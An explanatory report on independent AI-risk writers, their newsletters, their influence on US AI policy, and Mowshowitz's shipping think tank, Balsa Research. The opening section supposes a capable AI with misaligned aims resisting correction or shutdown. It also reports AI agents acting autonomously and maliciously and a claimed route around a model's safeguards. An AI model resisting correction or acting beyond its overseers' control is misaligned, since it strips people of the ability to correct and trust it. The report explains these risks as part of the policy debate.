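# Independent writers on AI existential risk and their influence on AI policy

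## Who the writers are and where policy can be influenced

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some independent writers argue publicly that governments should take this risk seriously. They publish analysis under their own names, usually on a blog or newsletter, outside any newspaper, university or AI company. Several later founded or joined organisations that try to change government policy, most of them in the United States.

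The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and the word "permanent" is an important part of it. Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as a horrible but "endurable" risk, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same test, mass unemployment from AI would be a grave problem but not an existential one.

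The core worry is that people could lose control of AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a mass of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so nobody can confirm that the system has the aims its makers intended. People can correct the system or switch it off while they can still outthink it. If it surpassed them at planning, science and persuasion, and its aims differed from theirs, it might resist correction and win. The radio reporter Martin Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, asked how companies would keep something smarter than us on our side if they built it. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

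Nobody can calculate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected guesses ranging from 99.99%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that it is far less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with contributions from more than 100 experts, also found that expert opinion on loss of control varies widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The report judged that the systems of early 2026 could not cause loss of control. By September, though,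 Axios was citing recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

No measurement settles how large the existential risk from AI is, so a government that wants to act has to decide whom to believe. This gives people who argue well a chance to influence policy that they would not have in a field such as bridge safety.

### From a mailing list to the White House briefing room

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* starts the story around 1995 with the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and discloses this. Bostrom was on the list, as were Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who then wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive as fast as possible. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an institute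 to speed its arrival.

He then changed his mind. In 2001 he published a technical agenda for designing a benevolent AI, but by Justen's account he never found an answer that satisfied him. His institute turned to studying the dangers of AI and in 2013 took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum about clear reasoning, where people discussed human-level AI years before most academics or journalists did.

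LessWrong had few readers, but some later became influential in AI. Greg Brockman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at his previous employer. Paul Christiano, who posted often, helped invent the method of training AI systems on human preferences that companies now use widely. The forum influenced industry long before it influenced government, and not always in ways its founder, Yudkowsky, would now choose. He is the best-known opponent of building superhuman AI, but in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build it, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding within weeks.

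Wide attention came in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the more capable GPT-4. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He explained why in an essay that TIME published on March 29. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions "is that literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every specialised chip sold and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

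The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at a White House press briefing. According to the White House transcript, he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the open letter's signatories wanted. He then quoted the line about everyone on Earth and asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", which drew laughter. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, thanked him for the drama and said several times that "a comprehensive process" was in place.

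People still cite the exchange as the moment the argument arrived in Washington. Doocy told Jean-Pierre that everyone would die unless there was an indefinite pause, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen if somebody built a superhuman AI. Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written in the essay that none of the danger depends on consciousness. Jean-Pierre replied by pointing to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which grew out of different concerns. Its five principles, as Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists them, include data privacy and protection from algorithmic discrimination. Justen traces the document to researchers who study bias in AI, many of whom regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Fox also asked the National Security Council for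 comment and had received none after more than 24 hours.

Other coverage focused on the most startling sentence, the one about an airstrike. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) used it to introduce Yudkowsky to readers. On March 31 he published a clarification saying that he had not proposed nuclear first strikes, only that countries enforcing a ban should accept some risk of retaliation. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

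Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much milder statement that had a wider reach. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its *April 2024 newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. Its staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop.

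### Writers, think tanks, campaign groups and companies

Guides to this debate usually sort people by what they believe. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices where many readers expect two sides, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six factions. Sorting people by what they do is more useful for tracing influence, because people who share a belief may have different jobs, funders and legal limits.

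An independent writer produces analysis and answers mainly to readers. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, publishes about five posts a week, most of them on AI, in his Substack newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* (thezvi). All are free to read, and paying subscribers get nothing extra.

A think tank researches public policy and tries to get its findings used. It has staff, a budget and usually donors. Balsa Research is a small example, funded by readers of Mowshowitz's blog.

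Campaign groups start with a demand and try to build pressure for it. Some organise protests and petitions. The online publication Transformer has a guide to several of these groups, including PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI. Other groups spend money on elections.

AI companies build and sell AI systems, and they also lobby. They or their executives fund campaigning on both sides of the debate over regulation. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that favours binding safety rules, while Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a political network that opposes state regulation.

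The writers disagree about Anthropic. Justen notes that people close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as hypocritical for warning of a danger while adding to it, and that others in AI safety see it as the cautious developer that might prevent a disaster. Outsiders understandably group the writers with AI companies, because company heads signed the same extinction statement as the companies' critics, and Anthropic's money supports candidates whom many safety advocates also like.

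The same person can also hold several of these roles. Yudkowsky has been a blogger, the founder of a research institute and an advocate of a treaty. Mowshowitz calls himself a journalist, founded Balsa and offers consulting at $1,000 an hour. Christiano moved from forum posts to technical research and then into government. The roles overlap partly because for years hardly anyone else worked on the subject, so whoever cared about it wrote the essays, raised the money and ran the organisation. Reputation accounts for much of the rest. A writer whom readers trust can more easily raise funds or get a meeting, but a blog by itself has no staff to follow a bill through committee. The overlap makes influence harder to trace. When an official takes advice from such a person, it may be unclear whether this is because of the blog, the institute or a private acquaintance.

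### Where outsiders can enter US policymaking

The easiest way for a writer to influence policy is to be read by officials' staff. A member of the House of Representatives can employ at most 18 permanent staff to cover every subject Congress deals with, and few of them specialize in AI. A writer who clearly explains a new model or bill on the day it matters saves them work. Some publications are aimed at this audience. Transformer, which describes its readers as decision makers, reported over 11,000 subscribers in 2026, though that figure does not show how many of them make policy decisions.

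Hearings are more formal. A committee's chair picks the subject, the majority party chooses most of the witnesses, and their testimony enters the public record. In the week of Doocy's question, Senator Gary Peters told Fox News that his committee had just held a hearing on AI and that he planned a series of them. Members don't have to legislate after a hearing, but it usually introduces them to experts and shows them which questions are respectable.

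Public comments are written submissions to a government agency on a proposed rule or action. Before most new federal rules take effect, the agency must publish a draft and accept comments from anyone. It must also respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. Agencies also invite comments on plans and strategies, but they aren't required to respond to those comments.

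Only a member of Congress can introduce a federal bill, but anyone can write one. Outside groups offer lawmakers ready-made legal text, called model legislation, or suggest changes to a draft already in circulation. A law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs a threshold that separates those models from the rest, and even changing one number can determine whether the law covers a company.

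Outsiders can also gain influence by being appointed to government jobs. When Justen wrote, Christiano was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. Opponents of regulation can take this route too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to penalise states that regulate AI, which David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had championed. A second attempt that autumn also stalled. In December Trump, with Sacks standing beside him, signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Because Sacks worked in the White House, he and his allies got much of what they wanted despite losing in Congress.

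Elections decide who holds these positions. Donors try to influence elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million. She warns against crediting the money with the results, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and many of the defeated candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway.

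Tax law determines which of these routes an organisation may use. Donors to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit can deduct their gifts, but the nonprofit may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, so research, general briefings and comments on agency rules mostly fall outside the limit. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely for its cause and do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction. In a 2024 reply to Roko, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that the institute did some work in Washington but that its 501(c)(3) status limited it. Some causes have one organisation of each kind.

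### Five degrees of influence

People who say that a writer "influenced policy" can mean very different things. Five degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. **Being read.** Officials or their staff see the work.
2. **Changing what is discussed.** A question comes up in a hearing, briefing or meeting that would otherwise not have come up.
3. **Changing a text.** Words or numbers in a bill, rule or plan differ because of the work.
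4. **Changing a decision.** A legislature passes or rejects something, or an official acts, and would have done otherwise.
5. **Changing a result.** The world differs in the way the writer wanted. In this case, AI is less dangerous.

Yudkowsky's essay reached the second degree within a day, for a few minutes and in garbled form. Nothing in the briefing suggests that it reached the third.

Even in small matters, there are many steps between being read and changing an outcome. Suppose a parent writes to the local newspaper about a dangerous road crossing. Every councillor reads the letter, and one raises it at the next meeting. The council adds a traffic light to its road plan, funds it and builds it. If accidents then fall, the letter may deserve some credit, but the council's engineers might already have recommended the light, or there might be fewer lorries because a nearby factory closed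 that spring. To credit the letter, we would have to know what would have happened without it. The difference between that and what did happen is the letter's counterfactual influence, which can't be measured by how many letters the newspaper receives.

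## How newsletters reach people who make policy

Congress has good reason to read outside writers. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that committee staff do most of the detailed work on legislation, and that there are now just over half as many of them as at the peak in the early 1990s. She adds that lobbyists often heavily shape the resulting bills or write them outright. Newsletter writers who want to explain AI to the remaining staff therefore compete with lobbyists who already have meetings scheduled and bill text drafted.

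Newsletter writers benefit from the volume of news. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (September 2026), Hendrix noted that a single safety report from Anthropic had set off several alarming stories at once, including Iran's use of the company's model to target US warships and a possible attempt to make biological weapons. Any of these stories might once have filled a news cycle. A newsletter writer picks out what matters and explains it for an overstretched legislative aide. An aide who keeps reading also gets into the habit of sorting later news the way the writer does.

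### Choosing and ranking the news

Zvi Mowshowitz, who first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes at unusual length in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Its core is a numbered roundup, usually sent on Thursdays, and large stories get their own posts. Between April 9 and April 23, 2026, he published eleven posts, including three on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and three on its Claude Opus 4.7.

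The December 3 roundup, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows how Mowshowitz ranks a week's news. He linked to fuller coverage of OpenAI's newest model and of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on what AI legislation should contain. He gave a paper by the Center for AI Safety one angry paragraph and promised more the following week. He gave three sentences to congressional testimony by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which some congressional aides would have put first. Readers who stop after the introduction still learn how he ranks the news, and he puts the most important headings in bold for those who read on.

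Transformer, the publication aimed at decision makers, is written for people with less time. One 2026 edition, *AI populism's safety problem*, opened with three one-line items under the words "need to know", including one about a senior Democratic senator's openness to the White House's AI framework, and then moved to a single main story. An aide could read those items between meetings. Mowshowitz's roundups, which often have thirty or more headings, suit someone who wants to find the week's arguments about one subject in one place.

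Mowshowitz warns on thezvi that because he works at this speed, he often corrects posts after sending them and can't fully check every item. He also lets sources declare a remark off the record after they have made it, which most journalists refuse to do. This presumably makes insiders more willing to talk to him, but it also means readers must sometimes trust judgments whose basis he can't reveal.

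### A policy proposal in one issue

The roundup from June 2026, *AI #173*, has 37 headings. Mowshowitz opens with the news that the White House had used export controls six days earlier to make Anthropic withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He then covers a test of whether AI models show the Christian virtues, a full-body medical scanner and the finances of several AI companies. The twenty-second heading is the first to cover two policy frameworks that Anthropic had published just before the government acted.

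Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's proposed safety framework clause by clause, responding to each. The framework would cover developers that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. He thinks the financial condition is the one that matters, since any company that rich will pass the computing threshold if it trains models at all. But he expects opponents to focus on 10^25, which sounds low, and ignore the financial condition. He would raise the number to 10^26 or drop it.

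The framework names four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz approves of these four but wants to add a catch-all category for unforeseen dangers. He says that if the government enforces the rules only through fines, the fines must be large. His main objection is that the framework doesn't cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, which he regards as one of the main ways things could go wrong. On loss of control, Anthropic offered further research but no concrete measure. He calls this "very disappointing" and suggests, at a minimum, looking for signs of the danger and stopping if they appear and nobody can think of a better response.

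A congressional aide could use much of this, because changing a threshold, adding a category and extending a rule to internal models are all amendments someone could draft in an afternoon. Mowshowitz considers this a light treatment because the framework wasn't a bill. He covers bills in a series called RTFB, an impolite abbreviation for "read the bill". An early example, *RTFB*, from 2024, examined model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

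Readers who come to Mowshowitz's newsletter for AI risk also get his wider political outlook, although he says he avoids the most partisan subjects. Anthropic's second framework proposed economic measures for three levels of unemployment, and he judges them largely as a free-market economist might. He likes loosening occupational licensing, thinks training grants do little good, and would rather the government tax people openly than hand out shares in the economy. In the same issue, he calls for an alternative to the Food and Drug Administration that patients could choose.

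Much of the issue consists of other people's writing. Mowshowitz quotes posts from X by policy analysts, company staff and MIRI's Nate Soares, including some who disagree with one another, and adds his own comments between them. An aide can follow an argument among Washington's AI specialists this way without following social media all week. However, Mowshowitz chooses whom to quote, and he doesn't read everything closely himself. He discusses a Google DeepMind paper on the path to superintelligence after having Fable analyse it, and tells readers he had no time to read beyond the abstract.

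### How a phrase catches on

The roundup's headings hardly change from month to month. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" came first in both the June issue and the November 5 issue, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both issues also included "The Quest for Sane Regulations" and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". The headings organize the roundup, but they also express opinions. "Mundane utility" covers everything useful that AI does today, and the adjective implies that something less mundane is coming. A "quest" for sane rules implies that regulation is desirable and that most current proposals aren't sane.

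Some readers pick up Mowshowitz's vocabulary. When he appeared on an AI podcast in August 2026, the conversation began with a "mundane utility check", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. It was his eleventh appearance, so the example shows a friendly host borrowing his phrase, but it doesn't show that policymakers use it.

Mowshowitz thinks repetition could matter anyway. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that governments in a crisis take blunt measures that people have already discussed and worked out, rather than designing careful new plans. He argued that someone who wants a pause in AI development to be possible in 2034 should therefore talk about it now, even with almost no chance of getting one soon. By this reasoning, a newsletter can be useful even if it changes no decisions for years. This is very hard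 to test before the crisis comes, and a writer whose ideas will never be used could make the same argument.

A dispute in November 2026 shows how quickly a label can spread among writers and how little control its users have over it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had published a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that people building dangerous AI should stop without waiting for their rivals and warn everyone else. Alexander supports a global pause but objected to making SURA the main demand. Mowshowitz (2026) replied on November 2, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

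A day later, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, replied on LessWrong. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. He described a conditional pause, in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to other work, and resumes if nobody follows. By the end of the month, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had taken up the term. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he explained it as advice to individual employees to leave at once and take their concerns to the media and governments.

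Within four weeks, three prominent readers had adopted the label but rejected the argument of the post that introduced them to it. Two of them were also discussing different things, one a company pausing and the other employees resigning, and either can happen without the other. Buterin's case shows that a writer can shape how someone thinks without winning their agreement on a particular policy. He says Alexander has been one of his heroes since his teens and that Alexander's essays of the 2010s became a cornerstone of his own philosophy, but he used those same essays to argue against Alexander.

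### Newsletters with other views

Not every newsletter read in Washington makes the case for extinction risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, began a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, which is also the title of their book about AI products that don't work as sold. They later renamed it *AI as Normal Technology*, after a 2025 essay where they argued that AI will change the world the way electricity did. In their view, new capabilities may arrive quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories take years or decades to reorganise around them, which gives society time to adapt. They therefore prefer policies that help institutions withstand accidents and misuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

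The progress of 2026 is evidence against the view that AI itself would improve slowly. It counts less strongly against the claim that adoption would be slow, which Mowshowitz's own roundup partly supports. In November he quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who put adoption among the 500 largest US companies at only about 50%, with very low spending. The writers mainly disagree about whether slow adoption protects anybody. If the main danger comes from systems inside a few AI companies, slow adoption by hospitals does little to reduce it.

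Opponents now use the phrase "normal technology" too. In the June issue, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei predicted powerful AI and then proposed remedies suited to an "AI as normal technology" world. He used the phrase as a criticism, without explaining it. Narayanan and Kapoor have been at least as successful as Mowshowitz at getting other writers to adopt their terms.

In *AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes about the people who warn of AI's dangers, including their donors, organisations and publicity methods. In a 2023 series on what she called the AI panic campaign, she described how groups worried about extinction had surveyed the public to find out which messages were most persuasive. Campaigns of every kind do this, and it doesn't show that the warnings are false, but it is useful for an official who wants to know whether the people sending letters about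 AI became alarmed independently. Her readers learn to ask who paid for a warning, rather than whether a proposal would work against a superhuman machine, as Mowshowitz's readers do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that current AI is less capable than its makers say, but he also wants it regulated. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The same day, Marcus (2026) told subscribers in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that he could accept Sanders's public summary, which called for a pause, but that the bill itself went too far. He was willing to consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but objected to a permanent ban by one country.

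Jack Clark started *Import AI* in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, so he is not an independent writer in the sense used here. He usually summarises a few research papers and briefly explains why each matters. He sees the technology from much closer than Marcus or Weiss-Blatt can, and he has a large financial interest in how governments treat it. He also meets officials as a company executive. In July 2023 he addressed the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI as a co-founder of Anthropic. A diplomat who now repeats one of his ideas could have got it from the newsletter, the speech, or Anthropic's lobbyists.

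### From specialists to a political columnist

Most voters and many politicians will never read a newsletter about AI, but its ideas can still reach them through people who do. In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that ideas often pass from the media to a small number of attentive people, who pass them on to everyone else. Matthew Yglesias, who writes about US politics in the newsletter *Slow Boring*, has described something like this happening to him.

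In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) traces his involvement with AI safety to March 2021, when he invited Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, onto his podcast to make the case for caring about it. Soon afterwards he talked to Holden Karnofsky, whom he had known for years and took very seriously. Karnofsky was turning his attention to AI and wrote about it on his own blog. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Yglesias has written about AI safety on and off since then and speaks regularly with people who work on it.

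Yglesias's account is good evidence that specialists influenced a columnist, because he says so and gives names and a date. But it is a single recollection after five years. Yglesias was curious enough to invite Piper in the first place. He recalls conversations, one of them with someone he already trusted, and Karnofsky would probably have had his attention without a blog.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, Yglesias "honestly didn't think much of it", because he had known for years that the AI companies employed many people with such fears. Almost everyone else was startled that someone would give up the job over them, and the resignation became a major national story. Yglesias concluded that over-familiarity with the subject had spoiled his news judgment. He then wrote a column explaining to general readers why worried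 employees mostly stay, and to long-time safety advocates why one of them leaving had made such an impression. His years of listening to specialists had prepared him to write it, but the public was interested because of the resignation and a run of security incidents.

Specialist newsletters probably have the same problem. Someone who writes about AI five times a week, for people who read about it that often, can easily forget which facts would surprise a member of Congress.

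### What is known about the readers

Published figures for these newsletters are scarce. Mowshowitz gives no subscriber count in his description of his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. An anonymous online profile by YesPress gives a figure of more than 33,000 but cites no source. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 1,146 issues and "hundreds" of paying subscribers. Paying gets them nothing extra, so their willingness to pay suggests loyalty, but it doesn't show what jobs they hold.

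The claim for Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter is a little more specific. Narayanan's biographical note in Asterisk's *Contributors* puts its readership at 50,000 and describes the readers as "researchers, policy makers, journalists, and AI enthusiasts". The note uses the newsletter's old name, *AI Snake Oil*, so the figure is probably out of date. The note also doesn't specify how many of the readers are policymakers.

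Mowshowitz is well regarded among people who follow AI closely. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, introduced him as a superhuman machine for absorbing information, and The Cognitive Revolution called him the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle. Both were promoting an interview with him, and neither described his audience in government. Mowshowitz (2026) went further in a Thanksgiving message in *AI #196*, writing that many people listen to his advice "in both public and private". He named none of them, and his promises of confidentiality might prevent him from doing so.

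There are some firmer signs of demand. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers he would speak at a conference in Washington in November 2026 about keeping up with AI on a limited time budget. Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, began selling firms one private hour with him each quarter for $7,500 a year, while keeping his weekly articles free, according to *The AI Patchwork Emerges*. If the most valuable part of a newsletter is the conversation it leads to, much of its influence will not show up in subscriber counts.

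Even an accurate subscriber count would be weak evidence of influence on policy. If one in a thousand of Mowshowitz's reported subscribers worked for a congressional committee, that would be 33 people. If they included the two or three drafting an AI bill, those 33 might matter more than the other 33,000 combined, yet the total would be almost the same without them. A subscription also doesn't show that anyone opened the email, read far into it or changed their mind. People tend to subscribe to writers they already agree with.

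Better evidence would come from surveying congressional and agency staff about which AI newsletters they read, how often, and whether they can name a question, amendment or memo that came from one. None of the figures above comes from such a survey. Without one, the best evidence is an official's own statement or a distinctive passage that appears in a bill soon after a newsletter proposed it.

Policy decisions can also happen without newsletters' influence, as with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. According to *AI #173*, Amazon told the Trump administration about a supposed way around Fable's safeguards. Officials telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they then imposed export controls late on a Friday afternoon. Mowshowitz thought the technical complaint made no sense, and wrote that any safety advocate who proposed such a measure would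 have been run out of town. He describes a decision shaped by a few officials, Amodei, and Amazon, which had access to the White House. His subscribers read the explanation only after the decision had been made. The government later let the models return.

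## Balsa Research, a think tank paid for by a blog's readers

Zvi Mowshowitz has also tried to help shape policy, as well as explain it to readers. In September 2022, *Announcing Balsa Research* introduced his project with Moshe Looks and Alyssa Vance to improve US federal policy. The project became a very small think tank. It works to reform the Jones Act, a 1920 law on shipping between American ports, and does not work on AI.

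Balsa is still a useful case. Mowshowitz tried to build an institution with money from his blog's readers, and his staff have published a budget and a rough estimate of their own influence, so outsiders can check more than they usually can.

### The argument for another think tank

Mowshowitz argued in *Why Balsa Research is Worthwhile* that almost none of Washington's many think tanks in 2022 did things designed to change policy. He wrote that their staff win money and status by pleasing donors and repeating the party line, so they focus on being seen to fight the other side. Hardly anyone does the dull preparation that reforms need, and simple improvements go unmade for years.

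One of Mowshowitz's examples was health care. Republicans promised for years to "repeal and replace" the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and by his account they had no serious alternative ready when they got the chance. That is a little unfair, since the House passed a replacement bill in 2017, though the Senate rejected every version it voted on. He was nearly as critical of groups closer to his own views. He thought libertarians were good at spotting bad laws but poor at making their case in a form officials would trust.

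Economists usually say instead that bad laws survive because a few people gain a lot from them and fight to keep them, while everyone else loses too little to notice. Mowshowitz (2022), in *Balsa FAQ*, accepted this but thought reformers could often afford to compensate those who would lose from a reform. If Congress repealed the Jones Act, for example, the navy could give the shipyards more work. His evidence that reforms failed for lack of preparation came mostly from his own observation and from talks with Democratic operatives. One reader replied under his essay that Democrats often complain that Republicans do prepare, keeping draft bills ready for when they win an election.

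Mowshowitz proposed a "full stack" organisation, one that would take a reform through every stage from research to elections. The table compares his plan with the progress Balsa Research reports in its 2025 fundraising letter, *Keeping Up Against the Joneses*, and on its website.

| Step in the 2022 plan | Balsa's progress |
|---|---|
| Model the problem and find reforms that would work and could pass | Published statistics on the Jones Act fleet and tracked where its ships sail |
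| Compile the proposals in a policy binder | Unfinished at the end of 2025; due in 2026 |
| Pay academics to measure costs and benefits | Funded two economic studies and invited proposals for another on jobs |
| Draft model legislation | Still to come in April 2026 |
| Publicise the findings | Published reports and posts; testified at a federal hearing |
| Lobby members of Congress and find champions | Decided not to lobby |
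| Support candidates, especially in primaries | Not started at the end of 2025; would need a separate 501(c)(4) |

Balsa has spent its time on the initial research steps. Mowshowitz put them first because he thinks officials respond to numbers from credible outsiders. He wanted academics rather than his own staff to produce the numbers, and he promised to publish results that contradicted his views. He had an estimate of $75,000 for a thorough study of one harmful law, a price he considered low.

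He also wrote that making a reform stick would take lobbying and campaign support, and Balsa now does neither. *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, which Balsa's staff updated in April 2026, explains that direct advocacy against the law has failed for a century and that one more voice would add little. Balsa intends instead to have good research and a draft bill ready for when politicians want to act. By its own count, it held more than forty conversations in 2025 with shipping companies, port executives, congressional aides and others, but general discussions like these don't usually count as lobbying.

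Balsa's current plan, which depends on somebody else creating the opportunity, is much more modest than the one Mowshowitz started with. In 2022 he wanted to find champions in Congress and reward them.

### Why a writer on AI has a think tank on shipping

The Jones Act requires any ship carrying cargo between US ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed, and to fly the US flag. Americans for Prosperity, a large advocacy group that opposes the law, reports in *The Jones Act Fails America* (2026) that 93 ocean-going ships qualify, down from more than 400 in 1950.

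American ships cost far more to build and run than foreign ones, and customers pay the difference. EconoFact cites a 2012 comparison by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that shipping a twenty-foot container from the US mainland cost $3,063 to Puerto Rico but $1,503 to the neighbouring Dominican Republic, where the Act doesn't apply. Defenders of the law argue that the country needs its own shipyards and trained sailors in case of war.

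Mowshowitz wanted a first target that offered a large benefit, had few real losers and did not divide the parties, and the Jones Act met these criteria. He also hoped that one success would attract support for the next. He named a harder goal, reforming the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Balsa still lists environmental review and housing as areas of interest, but its staff plan to stay with shipping unless they raise much more money.

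He considered having Balsa work on AI but left it to others. In the October 2022 FAQ he wrote that nobody had a good plan for dealing with the risk through policy. Export controls on AI chips seemed to him better than nothing, but "nowhere close to a full plan". If someone found good policies, Balsa could include them in a broader platform, while funders with more money and a narrower focus did the lobbying.

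Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mowshowitz's newsletter turned largely to AI, but Balsa kept working on shipping. Its focus reflects what he was writing about when he founded it. In the announcement he had cited popular posts on rules about child car seats, harbour dredging and the stacking of containers. Changing subject is much harder for an organisation that has commissioned economists to study freight than for a blogger.

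So a writer's think tank can work on subjects far from his main one. Many of Balsa's donors presumably read Mowshowitz for news about AI, and they pay for research on tankers because they trust how he thinks. Their trust carries over to shipping more easily than his knowledge does, since knowing a lot about language models is little help in working out how many ships can serve Alaska.

It also means that a victory over the Jones Act would be evidence that a writer with a loyal audience and very little money can affect a federal decision, but not that warnings about AI had changed AI policy.

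### Who pays

Balsa spent about $143,000 in 2025. It paid $87,000 in wages to Jennifer Chen, who runs the organisation day to day, and a policy analyst working ten hours a week. Mowshowitz took no pay. Balsa spent another $45,000 on research grants, $7,000 on travel and conferences, and the rest on accounting, legal fees and office costs.

In 2022 he expected to have four to seven full-time staff by the end of 2023. Balsa Research's *People* page lists three people, including him. The third is Chelsea Gray, a maritime policy analyst with a doctorate in environmental science and policy.

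Balsa's income is less steady than its spending. Its revenue fell from about $285,000 in 2024 to $48,867 in 2025, according to tax figures republished by Siviq, a site that collects data on nonprofits. It ended 2025 with about $134,000, slightly less than it had spent that year. In its letter to donors, Balsa asked for $200,000 and said it needed at least $50,000 to keep going through 2026.

Balsa Research says on its website that the "overwhelming majority" of its support comes from private citizens who read Mowshowitz's newsletter, and that it is "not beholden to any foundations, corporate sponsors, or government funding". It also says the newsletter has more than 30,000 subscribers, which makes the unsourced figure of 33,000 more believable.

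Balsa has also received money through a process very like a foundation's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list shows one grant to Balsa, of $33,000 for general support in 2024. Organisations apply to the fund, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and wealthy individuals provide the money. Balsa's grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk.

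If the sum arrived in 2024, it was about 12% of Balsa's revenue that year, so the claim about the overwhelming majority could still be true. Outsiders can't verify the claim because American charities don't have to publish their donors' names.

The same list includes a $200,000 "unconditional gift" from Tallinn to Mowshowitz personally, also in 2024. That is more than Balsa spent in all of 2025. Nothing suggests that Tallinn wanted a say in shipping research, but the gift helps Balsa too, because Mowshowitz's unpaid work is one of its main assets and the money helps him live without a salary. "Funded by readers" fairly describes most of Balsa's known income, but not this gift, which is the largest its founder is known to have received.

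### The 2025 export rule

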